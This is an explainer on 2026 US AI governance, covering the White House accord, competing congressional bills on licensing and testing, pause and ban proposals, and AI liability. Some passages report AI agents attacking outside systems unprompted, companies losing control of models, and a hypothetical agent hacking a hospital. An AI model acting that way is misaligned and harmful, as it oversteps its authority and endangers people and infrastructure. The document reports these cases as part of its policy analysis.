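In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The government kept the text private, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models.

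### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump signed another executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", a change that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The change in terminology is why the administration's AI task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

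The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The SI Force and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls on its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

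These commitments would bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The companies also set the internal standards themselves. Two weeks before the accord, the coalition whose letter Americans for Responsible Innovation published had told senators that companies decide how much voluntary commitments cover. It had asked for audits that were both independent and mandatory.

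| Measure | What it involves | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Up to 30 days of government access before release | No penalty |
| August framework | Government review of frontier models, on unpublished terms | Officially nothing, since it is voluntary |
| September accord, with December's dates | Safety team, auditor, internal controls, board review | No penalty |
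| Export controls on Anthropic, 12 June | Withdrawal of two models from the public | Penalties under export law |

### Does the government already approve releases?

Only the last row of the table involves legal force, and it applied to one company. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, nonetheless argues that the whole arrangement amounts to licensing and is "voluntary" in name only, and says experts across the political spectrum agree.

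The launch of GPT-5.6 came close to licensing in practice. OpenAI showed the government its plans, held back the general release on request, and went ahead 12 days later with the government's approval. Altman's "bad news" suggests that the company would have launched more widely if officials had not stepped in. OpenAI had also recently seen what the government could do when it didn't want the public to have a model.

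The Anthropic example is harder to interpret. Commerce restricted models that were already available, which is closer to a product recall than to refusing a licence. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models, and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Other developers could have concluded that the danger was in quarrelling with the Pentagon, and that a company on good terms with the White House could say no. The Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

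No developer is known to have refused a request to delay a release, so nobody knows whether the government would have enforced one. OpenAI may have agreed partly to protect its defence contract. The September accord doesn't show that releases required approval either, since its dated commitments concern monitoring inside companies rather than permission to release. The government seems to have run something like an approval system in June and July 2026, but it is unclear how far that system extended beyond those weeks.

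Even then it lacked much of what makes a licence useful to an applicant. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant has to show and allow it to challenge a refusal in court, but here the standards were secret. This strengthens the old objection that licensing favours incumbents, because the companies already talking to officials know what those officials want, while smaller rivals have to guess. Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could hypothetically name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

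Trump could do all this quickly because he needed nobody else's agreement, but the next president can undo it the same way. Trump himself repealed Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on the grounds that it threatened innovation. According to the Center, Biden's requirements were small compared with what Trump's administration has since built.

Some members of Congress want to give the government a proper legal power to shut down AI models, in place of the improvised one it has used. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require developers to build in a way to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have done.

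### The three bills in Congress

Legislators now draft much faster than in 2023. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after their discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In mid-September, Schiff (2026) said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions and that legislation was necessary to make all companies have them. He introduced the MONITOR Act less than 12 weeks later, on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December.

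| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft in the House | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
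| Rule for release | Approval required | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
| Lead sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |

The bills differ most on who should do the testing. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license and oversee independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check a developer's models and safety practices (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* traces the idea to an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who suggested that the government set the goals and let licensed private regulators compete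 over how to reach them.

Policy Gradients expects competition to keep verifiers fast and competent, since developers will avoid slow or expensive ones, and expects the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. But developers may also prefer lenient verifiers. To detect leniency, Commerce would need some of the technical expertise that private testing was meant to save it from hiring.

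The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that an industry of private assessors is worth building from scratch. It argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be quicker and more independent. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, would accept either approach as long as someone vets the models before release. The choice depends partly on the number of developers, because a government team that can cover 5 companies may not cope with 50, and a larger market would strengthen the case for private assessors.

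The SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test a model before a company deployed it, even internally. A rule that applies only on release leaves a company free to run a dangerous model on its own computers for months. In its September letter, the coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, which a release licence alone would not have covered.

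*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft also contains liability rules and limits on the pace of development. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, describes the bill more mildly than Jacobs does, as clear rules and "an outside set of eyes".

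The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill after July 2027, the next administration would be the first to apply most of it. Trump's Commerce Secretary could still issue emergency orders, but without the standards and routine tests meant to guide them.

FRONTIER is the mildest of the three, though its penalties are harsher than those in the state laws. The July version would let the federal government and participating state attorneys general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill text defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The damage threshold is double the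 one in SB 1047.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* found that a single line in the Act's definitions section created the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to write rules for developers' safety plans, license the verifiers and decide when they should lose their licences. That line does little to answer one of the objections to licensing in 2023, which was the lack of a capable agency.

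The July bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, the broadest support of any frontier bill in 2026. The U.S. House sent it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, which gives opponents an extra place to stop it. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about the revised version.

### The idea or only the name?

The FRONTIER Act brings back the word "license" but applies it to inspectors, whom the government would license. Developers would need no licence to release a model. Hashim and colleagues don't call their SAFE AI Act licensing, but it would let the government set the standards, test the models itself and keep a failing one off the market. Only MONITOR clearly proposes to license advanced AI and calls it licensing.

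CAISI's capacity matters whether companies need its approval to release a model or it only has the power to block releases. If companies need approval, a shortage of staff would delay every release, which would hurt developers and strengthen the argument about China. If CAISI can only block releases, a shortage would hurt the public, because a model comes out unless somebody acts in time.

OpenAI has moved part of the way back toward what Altman proposed in May 2023. Its 2026 blueprint would make evaluation before release compulsory, but the evaluator could not stop the release. That is more than Altman was offering in May 2025, and roughly the position of Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill. Compulsory testing now has fairly wide support, including from moderates and some Republicans. Only one Senate bill, from a Democrat, would require approval before release, though such approval was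 informal practice for a summer under a Republican president.

In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to issue the licences, but all three bills would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. In FRONTIER's July text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint its head. That same department took Anthropic's models away from the public while the administration was in a legal fight with the company. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, and a statute could give companies a route to court that they lack today. But a law that some Democrats want partly to limit Trump's discretion over AI would also give his Commerce Secretary a firmer legal basis for using that discretion.

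## What became of calls to pause AI or ban superintelligence?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No government imposed a pause. By December 2026, members of Congress had written bills to halt new data centres, to ban superintelligence and to limit how fast AI improves, and the heads of the leading American AI companies had said that progress should slow down.

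A pause temporarily halts or limits the development of more capable AI, while a ban has no end date. Campaigners for both have relied heavily on open letters, which take little effort to publish and are easy to misread.

### Five open letters

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats three well-known letters from 2023 and 2025 as signs of growing alarm about AI. Unions and religious groups then backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, according to *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026). In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement against a single company, Anthropic (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

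| Letter | Request | Signers | What officials did within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | No pause. Voluntary safety commitments from companies in July, Biden's executive order in October |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of researchers, plus the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 28 countries and the EU acknowledged possible catastrophic harm at a British summit in November |
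| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Over 100,000, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak | Trump's order against state AI laws in December, a bill for a permanent ban the next September |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | The same conditional ban, plus off-switches and legal accountability for companies | Union and religious bodies, and public figures from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice | Bills containing some of the same requests (the year ends in March 2027) |
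| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Recognition that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | Over 1,000 in six days, from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress | Too early to say |

Most of the official actions in the table also had other causes. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act long before the 2023 letters, and ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas. The clearest direct response came from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023.

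The number of signatures is poor evidence of feasibility, and polls measure public opinion much better. The number depends on whether the organisers let anyone sign online and how long they keep the page open, and it almost never goes down. Even if every signer of the pause letter had been an American adult, only about one in 9,000 American adults would have signed it.

The kinds of people who signed are more informative. Bannon was Trump's chief strategist and Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser, so a legislator in either party who backs the 2026 declaration can point to someone on their own side. Organisations also endorsed the declaration, including the American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members. A union has staff, money and members it can ask to call Congress, whereas a professor who signs a letter may do nothing more. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute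 also endorsed the declaration, but that commits the federation's unions to very little.

Another letter supports the view that the mix of signers matters more than the number. Pacing the Frontier, a statement by AI employees, led to the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The Statement on Superintelligence had far more signers, but no bill followed it for almost a year.

### What a signature is worth

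A signature is strong evidence that someone supports a measure only if supporters are much more likely than other people to sign. Suppose 90 percent of people who favour a pause would sign a general statement about extinction, and 60 percent of everyone else would too. If we thought someone was 20 percent likely to favour a pause, their signature would raise our estimate only to 27 percent. If the statement instead called for a pause, and 30 percent of supporters and 1 percent of everyone else would sign it, the same person's signature would raise our estimate to 88 percent.

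The extinction statement had the most powerful signers of the five letters and one of the weakest requests. Its single sentence named no policy, so Altman did not contradict himself by signing it in May 2023 and telling the Senate two years later that requiring government approval for AI would be disastrous. Even people who sign a specific demand may not act on it. Musk signed the pause letter and launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

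Vague conditions also let people who want different policies sign the same statement. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify who would decide when those conditions are met. A person who wants a pause and expects consensus in two years can sign it, and so can a person who wants a permanent ban and expects consensus never to come.

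Letters also leave out everyone who refused to sign, whereas polls report how many people said no. The organisers of a letter also choose whom to approach. About 90 political, community and thought leaders met in New Orleans in January 2026 while the Pro-Human declaration was being developed. The organisers deliberately did not invite AI companies, so the absence of company leaders among the declaration's supporters is not evidence of what those leaders think.

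The statement on Anthropic shows that a varied list of signatories can also mislead. A safety researcher may sign because the company is building dangerous systems, while someone who wants faster progress may sign because the company's warnings seem hypocritical. Both are critical of Anthropic, but they would probably vote opposite ways on a pause.

Selection also weakens Roussel and colleagues' argument that a series of letters shows rising alarm. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the letters the paper cites. Campaigners can publish a new letter whenever they like, so the number of letters partly measures how hard they are working.

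Organisers also adjust their requests to the reader. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm signed the letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. The signers described the risks from advanced AI as "plausibly existential" but asked for standards and audits, not a pause. They called these requests a minimum, so they may not have given up on stronger measures. They probably judged that senators drafting a bill that month could use a request for audits but would ignore a request for a pause.

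### From a pause to a moratorium on data centres

Companies could have followed the pause letter without a law. OpenAI happened to come close, since Altman told senators in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. But no leading company promised to wait, and Congress spent the rest of the year discussing licensing.

Dario Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down, but he still thinks the 2023 request was a mistake. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. They couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for that purpose would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

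This is a good objection to pausing for technical research, but a weaker one to pausing so that governments can prepare. A six-month pause would have helped the US government set up the testing office it then lacked, even if researchers could have learned nothing from the models they had. Amodei also runs a company that would have had to stop training.

On 25 March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat in the House, called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. This was the first federal proposal of its kind backed by a bill. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet several conditions. The conditions Gizmodo lists are government approval of AI systems before release, protection against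 higher electricity prices and climate damage, policies to prevent job losses, and a share of AI's economic gains for the public. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards.

A government can enforce a halt on data centre construction more easily than a halt on research, because building sites are easier to inspect than algorithms. But companies could keep training better models in the data centres they already have, so a construction moratorium would slow AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on new computing power.

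The moratorium would be hard to end because its conditions require another law, which 41 senators could block with a filibuster. Opponents therefore have a strong reason to defeat such a bill at the start. Gizmodo judged the bill's chances under Trump to be slim.

The bill's text quotes industry leaders to show that a slowdown is not a fringe idea. The version published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Both men's support depended on what others did, so neither statement committed a company to anything.

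A much milder bill responded to the same local anger about data centres without stopping anyone from building them, and it moved faster. The Ratepayer Protection Act passed a House committee by 52 votes to 0, and Republican leaders scheduled it for the floor in mid-September, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. It would require state regulators and some utilities to consider making large data centres pay for the power infrastructure they need, though Saunders points out that regulators could then reject the rule.

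### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, when he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

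The pause has no fixed length. Before it could end, the department would need money from Congress, a Senate-confirmed secretary, technical staff and finished rules. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by moving slowly or end it early by rushing out weak rules.

The effect of a ban also depends on how it defines superintelligence. According to the summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, but a system that only matches people in many fields would meet this definition. The best models already do so on a long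 list of mental tasks, so a strict regulator could decide that some existing products are illegal. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms of up to 20 years to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty" (the summary's term), which usually means dissolving the company.

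Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself. Polls found majority support when respondents were given no alternative. Cappelletti still thought the bill was unlikely to pass, because the Republican Congress had struggled to agree on much narrower rules. No committee has approved the bill.

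### The September dispute over slowing down

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, nine days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building better AI, which was drastically speeding up progress. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

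Amodei uses the word "pacing" for what he proposes, and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
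3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and asked governments to require its rivals to have them too. The evaluators come first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Amodei thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on safety.

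Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and so did Hassabis. But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that in the first days none of them named a model whose release would be delayed as a result. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models that September.

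Republican leaders rejected the idea within two days. Asked about it in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, told companies worried about speed to slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and opposed a moratorium, though he said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and company heads to meet first.

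Other Republicans were more open to restraint, though a month earlier calls for a pause had come mostly from the left. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down so that the government could catch up. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah ruled out a moratorium but wanted the federal government to do far more.

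Companies would find it hard to slow down by themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Without that support, each company can only slow down alone, losing customers while its rivals continue to create the same danger. For this reason, Hassabis and Amodei had made their earlier support for a pause conditional.

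The White House acted on the least demanding part of the plan. Its September accord called for outside safety checks, which Amodei regards as similar to his first step. The accord also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it proposed no limits on the rate of progress.

### Do the leading companies want protection?

Trump's allies in Silicon Valley saw the safety warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to lock in rules that suit them. Critics on the left made a similar accusation. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) call the coordination that Amodei wants "cartelization" and suggest that the real reason for a slowdown may be the companies' enormous spending. If the companies all agree to spend less, they can save money without falling behind one another. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but notes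 that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and doubts that its chief executive should set the pace for everyone.

Anthropic's own lobbying gave the critics more evidence. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. A company that wanted strict limits on everyone, including itself, would be unlikely to start with such a bill.

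Still, the charge fits licensing, whose costs fall hardest on small companies, better than it fits pacing. A limit on the most capable models restricts whoever is ahead and gives the others time to catch up, unless it also stops them from overtaking. Musk and Altman, whose companies were trying to catch Anthropic, therefore had reasons of their own to favor such a limit. The accusation also doesn't settle whether slowing down would make AI safer, because a policy can both reduce a danger and benefit its sponsor. It is a better argument for having a public agency set the limits than for having no limits.

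### The argument about China

Trump's remark about winning sums up the main objection to any pause, that China would continue while America stopped. When the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Roussel and colleagues examine this objection with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of AI, which would hurt both states. The benefit of winning safely is 1, and the harm from losing control is *C* on the same scale.

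A simplified example with two equally capable states illustrates the argument. A safe win is worth 1, losing the race is worth 0, and a catastrophic loss of control is worth −*C*. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the agreement and races, it is assumed to come first, with an 85 percent chance of a safe win and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 2.3. Once leaders believe that losing control would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause.

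In this example, a state that expects its rival to race should race too. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent whether one state races or both do, so a state that pauses alone gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk. Both states would prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other, which is why inspection is so important in proposals for a joint pause. In the full model, which has more variables, racing becomes more attractive when the two states are nearly level or feel sure that superintelligence is possible.

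So the objection about China is strong against a pause by America alone and weaker against a joint one. But the model doesn't establish whether a joint pause is feasible. Roussel and colleagues note that self-interest may not be enough, since states would also need a way to verify compliance. The 15 percent is their own estimate, drawn from surveys of researchers who disagree widely. The value of *C* that matters in practice is the one policymakers assume, and a president who says that the dangers "won't happen" has set it near zero.

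### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a more specific plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first and that it can be built safely. But he proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI.

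Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait matters more as the cycle gets shorter. If each model takes 120 days to produce its successor, a 14-day wait could make the cycle 12 percent longer. If AI does more of the work and the cycle shrinks to 30 days, the same wait could make it 47 percent longer, and a 75-day wait could make it three and a half times as long. These figures are upper limits, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait. The rule would hardly affect the slow progress of earlier years but would restrain a runaway acceleration.

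The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's voluntary version, a 14-day wait, is hopelessly short. In September he compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who offers to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changes the 50 to 85. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that after self-improvement takes off there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models before AI reaches the level he fears. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks. Six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add up to between 12 and 18 months. That is within the year or two that Amodei said in September he hoped to gain, so the legal version could achieve roughly what he says is necessary.

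The plan would also let a government agency block a training run or a release if a model had reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. If the agency blocked every frontier company at once, that would be a pause, even if Amodei used another name for it. Parekh compares the arrangement to a licence to train. In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for such research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

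Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay of their own a few hours later. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with companies raising the limits as safeguards prove effective. Parekh notes that they proposed no waiting period and named no one to enforce the limits.

### The pacing clause in the SAFE AI Act

Two days after Amodei's second essay, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act proposed a way to enforce such limits. It would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of frontier models. CAISI could also limit the inputs to development, presumably including computing power, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and self-improvement, and conclude that CAISI could in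 effect use it to ban fully automated AI research.

The clause is stronger than Amodei's speed limit in that it would let CAISI slow progress by any method, not only a waiting period. But it is weaker in that CAISI may choose never to use this power, whereas a waiting period written into law would apply automatically. An administration that opposes slowing down could leave the SAFE AI Act's bounds unset, or set them so high that no company would reach them.

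CAISI would also need a way to measure growth in capabilities. Tests become useless for this once models get nearly everything right, and a model can improve sharply at hacking while barely improving at anything else. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it doesn't cover progress that comes from better methods. The waiting period avoids this problem, since an inspector only needs to know when training ended and what the company used the model for afterwards.

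The clause has a better chance of surviving than its ambition suggests because it is one part of a long bill with a Republican sponsor, and members can support that bill for its testing rules without endorsing a slowdown. None of the three sponsors mentioned slowing AI down in the November release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announcing the outline. Hiding the clause in a long bill also makes it easy to trade away in committee, where opponents will notice it.

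### Where each version stood in December 2026

| Measure | Main supporters | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on training | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Discussed |
| Moratorium on new data centres | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Drafted as a bill |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence, with a pause on advanced AI | Sanders and Casar | Drafted as a bill |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Amodei | Discussed |
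| Power to limit growth in capabilities | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Drafted, as a discussion text |

No chamber has passed any of these measures. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets, and Trump can veto any that reach him until January 2029. If a new frontier model appears every four months, about six more generations will have come out by then, as many as Häggström allowed for.

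## What became of proposals to make AI developers liable?

Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm that an AI system causes, already exists in part, because judges apply old rules about careless conduct and unsafe products to new technology. Licensing and pauses, by contrast, need a new law or order. Most liability proposals would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, but a few would make it harder.

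Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to chase unpaid bills, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down its emergency room. Under negligence, the hospital has to prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, perhaps by skipping a test for hacking, and that this caused the harm. Under product liability, it has to prove that the agent was defective, for instance that a practical alternative design would have stopped it from using stolen passwords. Under strict liability, which courts apply to blasting with explosives, it only has to prove that the agent caused the damage, however careful the developer was. (The terms overlap, since some product claims don't require proof of carelessness either.)

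A lawsuit needs only one willing plaintiff to begin, while a bill has to survive every veto point to become law. If each of the 50 state attorneys general independently had a 5 percent chance of suing a company this year, the chance of at least one suit would be 92 percent. Winning is harder, because a judge can dismiss the case, an appeals court can reverse a verdict, and Congress can abolish a whole class of claims.

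### Liability drops out of two laws

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing critical harm. If a breach led to death, injury or damage, the state attorney general could have sued for damages as well as fines. Victims could not have sued under the bill, but their lawyers could have cited the duty in ordinary negligence cases.

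SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains no such duty. It caps fines at $1 million per violation, even if the damage runs to billions. The law does not restrict ordinary negligence claims and may help them a little, because a developer that ignored its own published plan will find it hard to convince a jury that it took reasonable care.

The European Commission also abandoned a liability proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which it had introduced in September 2022. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of a safety duty had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

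Europeans can still use the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a business whose systems an AI agent had hacked would have to rely on national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after the summer's incidents, some of which happened while companies were still testing their models. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, said the incidents had exposed gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. But fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so they don't compensate anyone an agent has harmed.

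### Chatbot cases

Families of chatbot users were the first to test AI developers' liability under American law. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to accept the companies' argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms.

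The case settled without a verdict or an appeal of Conway's ruling, which does not bind other trial judges. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* still calls it a critical legal question whether product liability law should cover AI at all.

Developers have also won in court. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

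Courts seem unlikely to let companies avoid liability by blaming their AI systems. Jones Walker, an American law firm, cites a Canadian tribunal's decision against Air Canada, which had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told a customer because the chatbot was a separate entity. American courts don't have to follow that ruling, but California has since enacted a similar rule, AB 316. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

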